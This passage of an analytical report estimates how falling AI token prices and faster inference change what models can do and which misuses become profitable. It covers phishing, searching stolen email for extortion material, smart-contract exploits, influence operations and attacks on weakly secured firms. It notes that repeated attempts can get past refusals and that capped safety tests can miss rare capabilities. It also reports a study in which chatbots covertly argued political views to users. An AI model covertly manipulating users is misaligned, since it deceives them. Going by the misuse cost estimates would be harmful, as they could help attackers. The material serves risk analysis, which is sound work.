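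There is much less data on speed than on price. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, partly from archived web pages. Archived price lists seldom record speed. A posted price is also normally the same for every buyer, while speed depends on prompt length, the provider and how many other people are using the service. Epoch AI warns that even its spot checks "vary substantially over time". Any estimate of yearly speed gains at fixed capability therefore rests on isolated comparisons, such as OpenAI's ninefold figure for Luna, and is less reliable than the price trends.

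### Capacity for agent work

The evidence is better on how much work all AI chips together can do. The usual measure is raw compute, the number of arithmetic operations the chips can perform each second. This can be misleading when memory is the limit, since chips that calculate twice as fast may generate no more tokens. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

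In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines the index with chip sales and finds that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Both increases came partly from additional chips. Each unit of raw compute could therefore support about 77% more agent work than a year before (4.6 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.77).

The two figures differ because agents depend heavily on parts of the system that raw compute doesn't measure. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* explains that agents reuse so much text that the system has to send each request to a machine that holds the right cache, or move the cache between machines. Long conversations can also fill the fastest memory and force the system to store some of the cache elsewhere. Faster arithmetic doesn't speed up these transfers.

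The total memory bandwidth of AI chips, meaning how much data they can read each second, has been growing faster than their computing power. In May, Epoch AI estimated that bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and compute 3.4-fold. Better use of memory also matters. *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026) compares two generations of Nvidia chips, Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin. Fast memory per chip rose by only about 3%, but the amount of agent work a dollar could buy rose up to 30-fold on a SemiAnalysis test. Elmeleegy attributes the gain to Nvidia's practice of designing chips, networks, storage and software together. The 30-fold figure is a best case from the company that sells the chips, so the average gain is likely to be smaller.

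A single rate of growth in speed can't describe every kind of agent. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the balance between calculation and memory varies substantially with the task and the model's design. An agent that operates a computer for hours may therefore benefit more or less from a new chip than a chatbot that answers short questions.

### Time spent outside the model

An agent also spends time waiting for web pages to load, programs to run and tests to finish. A faster model leaves these waits unchanged:

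new time = time spent on everything else + (model time ÷ gain in model speed)

Suppose a software job takes an hour. The model accounts for 36 minutes, or 60%, and tools, networks and tests take the other 24. A model that is ten times faster finishes its part in 3.6 minutes, so the whole job takes 27.6 minutes, which is only about 2.2 times faster. Even if the model answered instantly, the other 24 minutes would remain, so the job could never be more than 2.5 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The next table shows how much this limit depends on the model's share of the time.

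| Model's share of the original time | Job speed-up, model 2.5 times faster | Job speed-up, model 10 times faster | Job speed-up, instant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 1.6 times | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |

For the middle job, paying double for a fast mode would save about 22 minutes of the hour. Each further speedup saves less. Once the model is ten times faster, it accounts for 13% of the job's time, and doubling its speed again would save less than two minutes.

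The 60% share is an assumption, and the usual benchmarks do little to test it. SemiAnalysis' agent benchmark replays recorded coding sessions that include pauses between turns (SemiAnalysis, *About InferenceX*). But it measures how well a system serves each call to the model, and does not check whether the agent completed the job (SemiAnalysis, *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*). Artificial Analysis runs a similar test that counts how many agents a system can support per megawatt at set speeds. Such benchmarks are also new. MLPerf Endpoints, another test that includes agent work, was at version 1.0 when NVIDIA (2026) published its results on it in November.

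The time an agent spends waiting for tools and tests can shrink too. These run mostly on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible*, links agents to a surge in demand for those processors. If faster tools halved the 24 minutes of waiting, the job would take 15.6 minutes with the tenfold faster model, nearly four times as fast as the original. An agent can also run several tests at once, or hand parts of the job to other agents, if the parts don't depend on one another.

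Waiting delays each job much more than it limits how many jobs can run at once, because the chips can serve one agent while another waits for a test to finish. A fraudster whose victim takes a day to answer an email gains almost nothing from a model that writes replies faster, but can hold thousands of such conversations at once. An intruder who writes and tests code on their own computer doesn't have to wait for a victim to respond, so a faster model does more to shorten the time needed to complete the attack.

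## Can cheap repetition produce abilities that a single attempt lacks?

An intruder who tests attack code on their own computer can try again after every failure. If each attempt costs little, the intruder can afford many, so a model that nearly always fails may still succeed eventually. A lower price can therefore let people do things with a model that they probably couldn't do in a single attempt.

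Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which leaves:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance of success on each attempt, is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 460 attempts give 99%. A test that ran the model only once would almost certainly record a failure. The same arithmetic applies to safeguards, since a model that refuses a harmful request nearly every time may still comply once in many attempts.

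The expected cost per success is c ÷ p, where c is the cost of making and checking one attempt and p is the chance that it succeeds. This is the same calculation as for the cost of a usable result in the second section. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this figure to compare models. Suppose a weak model costs 1 cent an attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, while a strong model costs 50 cents and succeeds 80% of the time. If checking is free, a success costs 20 cents with the weak model and about 63 cents with the strong one, so the weak model is cheaper. But if someone has to spend $1 checking each attempt, a success costs $20.20 with the weak model and $1.88 with the strong one.

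*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 reported problems in real software, where automatic tests check whether a fix works. An open-weight model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system then available solved 43% with one attempt. With five attempts, the DeepSeek model solved more problems than either of two more expensive models did with one, as the table shows.

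| Model | Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

Newer models show the same pattern. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave a small model, Tmax-9B, 32 attempts at each of a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Tmax-9B solved 84% of them at least once, while a larger model, GLM-5.2, solved 73% on a single attempt. When both models had the same number of attempts, GLM-5.2 did better, but its lead shrank from 18 percentage points with one attempt each to 8 with 32.

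A model with a lower price per token can cost more per correct answer. Erol and colleagues estimated the cost of a correct answer to a problem from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, assuming that the user would hire a human expert whenever that was cheaper. The cost was $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B, a small and very cheap model, and $2.03 with o3-mini, a reasoning model with a much higher price per token. On hard problems, the small model succeeded so rarely that its low price hardly mattered.

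### When more attempts don't help

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using it with an average success rate over many problems can mislead. If a model always solves half the problems in a set and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50%, and it will still solve only half of them after a thousand more attempts at each.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, solved mathematics problems in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. The estimate based on the measured success rate for each problem was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to another model may not help much either, since Gemma-7B, from a different developer, tended to fail on the same problems.

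It is hard to tell whether a model cannot solve a problem or solves it only very rarely. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a small coding model failed every run on 59% of 263 tasks, with 6 to 31 runs per task. It also notes that a task with a 10% success rate would go unsolved in eight runs 43% of the time. Safety tests seldom repeat a task hundreds of times, so they can miss rare successes. A model with a 1% chance of success would fail 30 runs in a row about 74% of the time. An assessor might conclude that it lacked the ability, while an attacker who paid 10 cents an attempt could expect to pay $10 for a success.

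Repeated attempts may also be too similar to help much. *SWE-Trail* (2026) examined a coding agent's five independent attempts at each of a set of software problems. The agent often tried to repair the same places in the code, even when every attempt failed, although it did not simply repeat the same steps. Training can make this worse. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines a form of reinforcement learning that can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts. The model with the better single-attempt score may then be less useful to someone who can run many attempts.

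*QuasiMoTTo* (2026) proves that if each of k attempts has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success can't exceed k × p, however varied the attempts are, so it stays at zero when p is zero. If p is 1%, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and varying them well could in principle raise that to 100%.

This limit no longer applies once an agent learns from its failures, because its later attempts are then more likely to succeed than its first. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the extra submissions raised the share solved by 9 percentage points without feedback and by 25 when the model was told whether each answer was right. Even with feedback, models sometimes kept submitting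 nearly the same answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, 31% of runs failed for this reason, and only 0.3% failed because the model had used up its tokens.

An agent can also spend extra tokens on one long attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives an example in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. The 50 million tokens would also be enough for 25 attempts of 2 million each. If the model has a 5% chance on every task, 25 short attempts would solve 72% of the tasks, compared with 30% for one long attempt. If it instead always solves the same 5% of tasks and fails the rest, 25 short attempts would still solve only 5%.

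Some tasks are too long for short attempts. AISI estimates that the simulated network intrusion described in the first section would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A thousand attempts of a million tokens each would probably all run out of tokens before finishing. Newer models also seem to make better use of long attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten attempts, the gain over one long attempt was generally smaller for newer models. On a set of advanced mathematics problems, three of the newest models did worse with ten attempts than with one.

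AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on difficult tasks was lowest when they limited attempts to an intermediate length. Very short attempts rarely finish, while very long ones waste tokens after the agent has made a fatal mistake. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, so small groups can already afford this kind of repetition.

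### Knowing which attempt worked

Someone also has to recognize which attempt succeeded. Brown and colleagues generated up to 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. With 100 answers per problem, at least one was right for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 the figure was 98.4%. But when they chose one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, going from 100 to 10,000 answers raised the share of problems they got right by less than one percentage point, to about 41%.

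Iyengar attributes this to the checker's mistakes. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts with a 1% success rate, and a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. It will accept about 10 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so a user who picks one of the 60 at random will be right about 17% of the time. A million attempts would give the same 17%, because the numbers of right and wrong answers accepted grow in proportion. If the checker accepted only one wrong answer in 1,000, the user would be right about 91% of the time.

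Repetition averages out random errors but not consistent ones, so asking more AI judges doesn't solve the problem when they share the same weaknesses. On one set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), scoring each candidate 16 times instead of once raised a judge's accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%.

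Software exploits are easy to check. An attacker can run the code against a private copy of the target program and see within seconds whether it breaks in, without alerting anyone. A proof written in a formal language such as Lean is just as easy to check, because a program can confirm every step. Code that comes with good tests is nearly as easy to check, although *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) warns that wrong programs sometimes pass their tests.

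Persuasion is harder to check because the test is another person's reaction. That person may take days to respond and will remember the first attempt, so a second attempt is not independent of the first. Strategy is even harder to check because a company that follows a plan sees only one outcome, perhaps a year later, and never learns how the alternatives would have turned out.

Laboratory tests often show clearly whether an attempt worked, but they are slow. They can also be expensive. If a model designs a molecule for $1 and testing it costs $500, making the model free would lower the cost of each attempt by only 0.2%. A more capable model would help much more because fewer experiments would fail.

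The test results broadly match this division. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that extra tokens help most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual token budget.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit, even when the motion starts smoothly. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the proof, which came 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 had worked the whole time, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 agent-years.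 The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the run.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. Each agent averaged 13 million tokens over the 88 hours, or 41 a second, which is about the speed of one leading model in the May table. A single agent writing at that speed would have needed a century to produce the same total.

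OpenAI gave different groups of the 10,000 agents different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof, and encouraged them to try different approaches. Agents within a group exchanged messages, and OpenAI later passed the most useful ideas from each group to others. It also gave the agents a solution to a related problem, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours, and switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through. Because the attempts differed and weren't independent, the formula above can't show how much the number of agents contributed. OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a single agent, or with 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate.

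The agents also built on human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the strategy behind the solution. Another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had used OpenAI's tools to work on related problems and questioned whether the company's model had benefited from his sessions. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw his work, but says it can't rule out that anonymized data from it helped improve its models.

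The result was usable because it could be checked reliably. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. People still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the original problem, but that is far less work than checking a long proof line by line.

In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million, in line with the "several million dollars" that an OpenAI researcher estimated to Quanta. OpenAI used a stronger, unreleased model, so its real costs may have been quite different. If the price of such work fell by a factor of 13 each year, a $6.5 million run would cost $500,000 after one year and about $38,000 after two. If the price fell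 by a factor of five each year, the run would still cost $260,000 after two years.

OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumor that others had solved two of the prize problems. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumor that a program has a flaw can be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. News that a solution exists makes a large search more worth trying, and falling prices let more people afford one.

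### Is cost part of capability?

Nobody can measure peak capability directly, because every test stops at some budget. AISI estimated the longest cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a person would take. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million.

As prices fall, users can move further along this curve. Someone who can afford 2.5 million tokens per task today could afford 50 million after a twentyfold fall. That would take about 14 months if prices fell thirteenfold a year, or 22 months if they fell fivefold a year. This is also why it matters whether Denain, writing for Epoch AI, was right that new abilities don't stay expensive for long.

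Repeating separate attempts can also make success likely when a single attempt would probably fail. As the price per attempt falls, a fixed budget buys proportionally more attempts. Suppose an attacker has $100, and each attempt costs $1 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 10%. If the price falls thirteenfold, the same $100 buys 1,300 attempts and the chance rises to about 73%.

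A critic could conclude that cost is part of capability rather than a separate source of risk, because the model could always do the task given enough tokens and a cheap test failed to show it. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown proposes replacing single scores with curves showing how performance changes with the amount of compute, and updating safety frameworks to account for heavy use. If developers tested models at the largest budget anyone was likely to pay for, later price cuts would reveal no new abilities.

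That would work best if performance levelled off at an affordable token budget. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that it did on several benchmarks, and that models trained with more computing power scored higher at any token budget. To reach 70% on the science exam GPQA Diamond, models trained with a tenth as much computing power needed about 14 times as many tokens. Repetition can therefore make up for some weakness in a model, but at a growing cost. In AISI's tests of short hacking tasks, however, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a developer may not find where performance levels off for the abilities that matter most.

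Even a complete curve would not show how many people can afford each point on it. A lower price adds attempts but not ability when a model already does a task reliably, such as writing a passable fraud message. It can add both when the task succeeds only after a long search, and it adds nothing when the model can't do the task at any budget. Cost and capability can therefore be separated for routine misuse, but not for work near the limit of what a model can do.

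Whether a developer sets a safety test's budget in tokens or dollars affects how long the test remains valid. If the budget is in tokens, a price cut leaves the result unchanged, even though more people can now afford to reproduce it. If the budget is in dollars, every large price cut is a reason to run the test again. A dollar budget also allows a comparison with human labor. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that AI bills can rise because models take on longer jobs, or because they spend more relative to what a person would charge for the same job. If an attack costs $10,000 with AI and a criminal could hire someone to do it for $5,000, using AI saves no money. After a fourfold fall in price, the AI attack would cost $2,500, half what the person charges.

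Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same saving twice. If a price cut lets an attacker make 100 attempts on a target instead of one, a forecaster can count these as 100 attempts or as one attack with a higher chance of success. Putting both into the harm identity would exaggerate the risk, because the attacker can spend the money only once.

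## Which kinds of misuse start to pay when attempts become cheap?

An attack makes financial sense for a criminal when the expected gain is larger than the cost:

p × V > c + h

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, V is what the attacker gains from a success, c is the AI cost of an attempt, and h is every other cost, such as getting access to victims, laundering the money and the risk of arrest. V differs from the harm per success in the first section because a victim can lose far more than the attacker gains.

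Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing in $500, so p × V is 50 cents. If the AI costs $2 per attempt, the attacker loses at least $1.50 per attempt on average. At the average rate Roodman found, the AI's cost would fall thirteenfold in about a year, to about 15 cents. The attack would then make money if the other costs were below 35 cents per attempt.

| Other costs per attempt | Profit with AI at $2 | Profit with AI at 15 cents | Profit with free AI |
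|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | −$1.60 | $0.25 | $0.40 |
| $0.40 | −$1.90 | −$0.05 | $0.10 |
| $0.60 | −$2.10 | −$0.25 | −$0.10 |

If other costs are 10 cents, only the price of AI makes the attack unprofitable, and a year of falling prices is enough to make it pay. If other costs are 40 cents, the price of AI has to fall twentyfold, which takes about two months longer. If other costs are 60 cents, the attack loses money even if the AI is free.

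A price cut also changes little when an attack is already profitable. The attacker makes slightly more on each attempt, but the number of attempts depends on other limits, such as how many victims or bank accounts the attacker can reach.

When AI takes over a job that a person used to do, a token cost in c replaces a wage in h, and that cost then falls with token prices.

### Personalized phishing

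AI-written phishing was already cheap in 2023. According to *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023), a personalized email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) estimates that an attacker using a language model would pay $0.25 for an ordinary phishing attempt and $0.34 for a fully automated personalized one, which is much more likely to work.

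*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested spear phishing emails on 101 people recruited through universities. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but did not know the study was about phishing. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click a link. Emails by human experts got 54%, as did emails written by an AI tool that had researched each person online. When a person checked and edited the AI's work, the rate was 56%. Each group had only about 25 people, so small differences between the rates mean little.

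The team then estimated the profit, assuming that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payout and that a payout is worth $136. The next table uses those figures and a value of $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage, for the attacker's time.

| Type of email | Attacker's time | Expected gain | Total cost | Profit per email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 15 minutes | $0.37 | $1.38 | −$1.01 |
| Written by an expert | 30 minutes | $1.73 | $2.75 | −$1.01 |
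| Fully automated | 1 minute | $1.72 | $0.14 | $1.58 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from using less labor. The AI cost 4 cents an email, so free AI would have raised the $1.58 profit by only 4 cents. Token prices were therefore no longer the main limit on this kind of phishing by 2024, and the large price cuts since then have probably made little difference to it.

These profit estimates are probably too high. The conversion rate comes from ordinary online marketing, and Heiding and colleagues left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. By their figures, an attacker spends a total of $11 to send about 79 automated emails for each $136 payout. If stealing and laundering that sum cost more than $125, the campaign would lose money, and cheaper tokens could not make it profitable.

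The attacker also has to build the system, which Heiding and colleagues estimate takes 260 hours of skilled work, or about $16,000. A campaign would recover that after about 10,200 emails. Coding agents have probably reduced this setup cost, so cheaper AI may now help phishers more by making the system cheaper to build than by making each email cheaper.

Better filters could make token prices matter again. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of 363 phishing emails. If every recipient had a filter that good, the expected gain from an automated email would drop from $1.72 to just under 5 cents. The AI and the sending address together cost 5 cents, so the email would no longer be profitable. If the AI then became thirteen times cheaper, the total cost would fall to 1.3 cents and the email would be profitable again, provided that it took none of the attacker's time. The filter flagged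 no legitimate emails, but the test included only 18, too few to show how often it would block real ones.

### Stolen data and little-used software

Most ransomware attacks every victim the same way, by encrypting files and demanding money for the key, because working out what each victim would pay most to protect takes too much labor. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models could do that work. They tested the idea on about half a million old, public emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron.

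Searching the emails for passwords cost $1.50 with an older search tool and $60 to $100 with the cheapest language models. The older tool found just over 300 passwords, and nearly a third of its results were false alarms, while a language model found more than 600 with under 5% false alarms. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the language model was the better choice if each password was worth more than 40 cents. After a thirteenfold fall in the model's price, that threshold would be about 3 cents.

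Looking for blackmail material was much more expensive. Only one of the models tested could do it reliably, and running it on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars. It correctly identified one employee who was having an affair. If the search cost $3,000 and produced one usable secret, the attacker would have to extort at least $3,000 to break even. A thirteenfold fall in the price of the search would reduce that to about $230. The attacker would still have to steal the emails, make a credible threat and collect the money without being caught, which could easily cost more than $230.

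Valuable finds can be rare. A search for financial documents among a million web images cost roughly $10,000, at about a cent an image, and found 12 images with real financial information, or more than $800 for each. People also had to look through 210 flagged images to find those 12, and most of the 210 were stock photos and other harmless pictures.

Cheap AI can also make obscure software worth attacking. Finding a flaw takes a lot of work however few people use the program, so attackers have concentrated on popular ones. Carlini and colleagues had a model examine 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, for $270. It reported flaws in 54 of them, of which 19 were real and three were serious. Each serious flaw therefore cost $90 to find, on average. To recover that from fewer than 1,000 users, an attacker would have to make more than 9 cents from each.

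Carlini and colleagues judged that this did not yet pay, and the $90 leaves out their labor. They checked all 54 reports by hand. At $5 a check, that would have added $270 and doubled the cost per serious flaw to $180. If the AI price then fell thirteenfold, each serious flaw would still cost $97, because the cost of checking would stay the same. Checking has probably become less of an obstacle since 2025, because newer agents can test many flaws themselves. Finding flaws in little-used software is therefore a good candidate for misuse that becomes profitable as AI gets cheaper.

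### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers cryptocurrency. A flaw in one may let an attacker take the money without deceiving anyone or negotiating a ransom. The code is often public, and an attacker can test an exploit on a private copy of the blockchain. This keeps other costs low, so whether an attack breaks even depends mostly on the price of AI.

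In a 2025 project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues had GPT-5 examine 2,849 recently created smart contracts, once each, in simulation. The contracts had no known flaws, and each had at least $1,000 available for trading. GPT-5 found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. The total cost was $3,476, an average of $1.22 per contract.

The profit was $218, or about 8 cents per contract examined. Additional costs of more than 8 cents per contract would have turned it into a loss. The table shows what the same scan would earn at lower AI prices, assuming it found the same two flaws.

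| AI price | Cost per contract | Cost of the scan | Profit | Average gain per flaw needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | $1.22 | $3,476 | $218 | $1,738 |
| Five times lower | $0.24 | $695 | $2,999 | $348 |
| Thirteen times lower | $0.09 | $267 | $3,427 | $134 |

A thirteenfold fall in price raises the profit almost sixteenfold and makes smaller targets worthwhile. Xiao and colleagues excluded more than 20,000 contracts with public code because each had less than $1,000 available for trading. At the original price, an attacker who found flaws at the same rate would have needed an average of $1,738 from each flaw to break even. At the lowest price in the table, contracts holding a few hundred dollars could be worth examining.

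Two flaws are a small sample. The larger was worth about $2,500, so the scan would have lost money if GPT-5 had found only that one. Attackers also compete with one another and with people trying to protect the money. Four days after the agents found the smaller flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. Someone else rescued the money exposed by the larger flaw. As scanning gets cheaper, more people will probably look for the same flaws, and each will find fewer still available.

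According to Xiao and colleagues, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit also fell by 70.2% over four generations of Anthropic's models, so the same number of tokens would produce about 3.4 times as many exploits. A chart caption in their report gives a fall of 65.8%, which implies 2.9 times as many. Both figures are for tokens rather than dollars. The newer models were also more capable, so the fall did not happen at a fixed level of capability.

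By 2026 an attacker could choose between models with similar results and very different prices. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 contracts that real attackers had robbed. The score for each contract was the share of the original attacker's profit that the agent took in simulation.

| Model | Average score | AI cost per contract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | $2.39 |
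| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | $4.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.6% | $0.37 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro got 87% of Opus 4.7's score at a twelfth of the price. But Huang and colleagues told the agents where each contract's flaw was and what kind it was. A real attacker would first have to find a flawed contract, and in Xiao and colleagues' scan, almost all the money went on contracts where GPT-5 found nothing. The prices in the table therefore cover only exploiting a known flaw, and a full search would cost much more per success.

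### Influence operations

A propagandist usually wants to change opinions rather than make money, so V is hard to put in dollars. The cost of content is easier to estimate. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) used reported wages and workloads at Russian propaganda organizations to estimate that a human-written social media post cost 44 cents on average. Generating one with a language model cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents.

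Musser thought most operations would still have a person check the posts, so the second section's formula for the cost of a usable result applies here too. Suppose a person can check posts five times as fast as they can write them, the AI costs 1 cent a post, and three-quarters of the posts are usable. Checking costs 8.8 cents a post, so a usable post costs about 13 cents, 70% less than a human-written one, which matches the largest saving in Musser's estimates. If the AI then became thirteen times cheaper, the cost would fall only to about 12 cents, because nearly all of it is already the checker's wage.

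An operation that posted AI-written text unchecked would also save the wages paid for checking, and Musser suggests that this could work when the aim is only to distract people. But Musser's model leaves out the cost of running fake accounts and getting people to see the posts, which for some operations is higher than the cost of writing them.

Getting people's attention may be the harder problem. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while a single openly persuasive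 conversation moved it by 21 points.

The chatbot seldom had an opening to deliver its message. It raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never received the message. This happened even though the team chose a subject connected to work and money, and added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the result. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who did receive the message moved about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose chats offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The team suggests that a brief mention in a conversation about something else is much weaker than a sustained argument. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled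 about 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per open one.

For a company that already runs a chatbot, adding a political instruction costs almost nothing in tokens. The main risk is that it might drive users away. Participants who used the persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it felt biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. An outside propagandist has to get people to start a conversation and stay in it. Cheaper tokens solve neither problem, although cheap AI could still help an operation that already has an audience. Velez and colleagues add that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

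### Organizations that used to be too poor a target

Many organizations have weak security. In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained any staff in security during the previous year. Many organizations with weak security have still escaped serious attack. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations" and argue that they have been safe mainly because attacking them was not worth a skilled person's time.

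The break-even condition shows how this protection could disappear. Dividing both sides by p gives the smallest gain that makes a target worth attacking:

smallest worthwhile gain = (c + h) ÷ p

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and costs $20 for AI and $5 for everything else. The attacker will ignore any organization that would yield less than $2,500. If the AI price falls thirteenfold, that minimum drops to about $650, and many small firms may become worth attacking. Even if AI were free, the minimum would be $500 because the other costs remain.

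Murphy and Stone expect the other obstacles to shrink as well. Attacks have needed skilled people at many stages, and they are scarce. The ransomware group Conti, for example, advertised jobs that required considerable knowledge and training. If an AI agent can run more of the attack, the group needs fewer people, and people with less training can start their own groups. The risk of arrest may also fall, because investigators identify attackers partly by their working hours, habits and reused code, and an AI agent may leave fewer of these clues.

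Investigators will develop new methods too, so the effect on arrests is uncertain. Murphy and Stone expect attackers to have the advantage at first. They also doubt that weakly defended organizations would catch up quickly, because security staff are already scarce and a wave of attacks would lead many firms to try to hire them at the same time.

The main reason to doubt the argument is that an organization can be easy to break into and still not be worth attacking. Murphy and Stone cite a 2012 analysis in which Herley concluded that attackers prefer victims they are very likely to make money from once they break in. A small firm may have good backups, no valuable secrets or no money to pay a ransom. If such firms are common, most possible attacks will never happen, however many systems are insecure.

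Cheaper AI weakens this objection but does not remove it. An attacker who can read stolen files cheaply can find out sooner which victims are likely to pay, as in the Enron test. Someone must still persuade each victim that paying will solve the problem, agree on an amount and move the money out of reach of the police. A language model can write the messages, but more ransom payments give investigators more transactions to trace. The number of break-ins could therefore rise much faster than the number of ransoms paid.

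The forecasts from Murray and colleagues are consistent with an uneven effect. In their models, AI increased the expected harm in seven of nine attack scenarios. It helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code there and causing damage. These are all parts of the attack itself, so gains there could leave collecting and laundering money as the bottleneck.

More break-ins would do harm even if few of them made money. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims sent the attackers only about $250,000. WannaCry may not have been an ordinary attempt to make money, since investigators attributed it to North Korea and its purpose remains unclear, but it shows that an attack can be very destructive even when it earns little. If cheap AI makes more attacks worth trying for a few hundred dollars,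 victims could lose far more than the criminals gain.

### Biological weapons

Materials and skill probably limit biological weapons far more than the price of tokens does. Murphy and Stone write that a person can launch a cyberattack from a laptop but needs access to a laboratory to make a new biological weapon. Someone who wants to cause mass harm doesn't need to make a profit, only to be able to afford the attempt and carry it out.

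Suppose a project needs $100,000 for equipment, materials and staff, and $5,000 for AI. If the price of AI fell to a thirteenth of its current level, the project would save about $4,600, less than 5% of the total. As with other laboratory work, a more capable model could matter much more than a cheaper one, especially if it let less skilled people do the work. The price of AI would matter mainly if that help required a very long and expensive computation, because more groups could afford it at a lower price.

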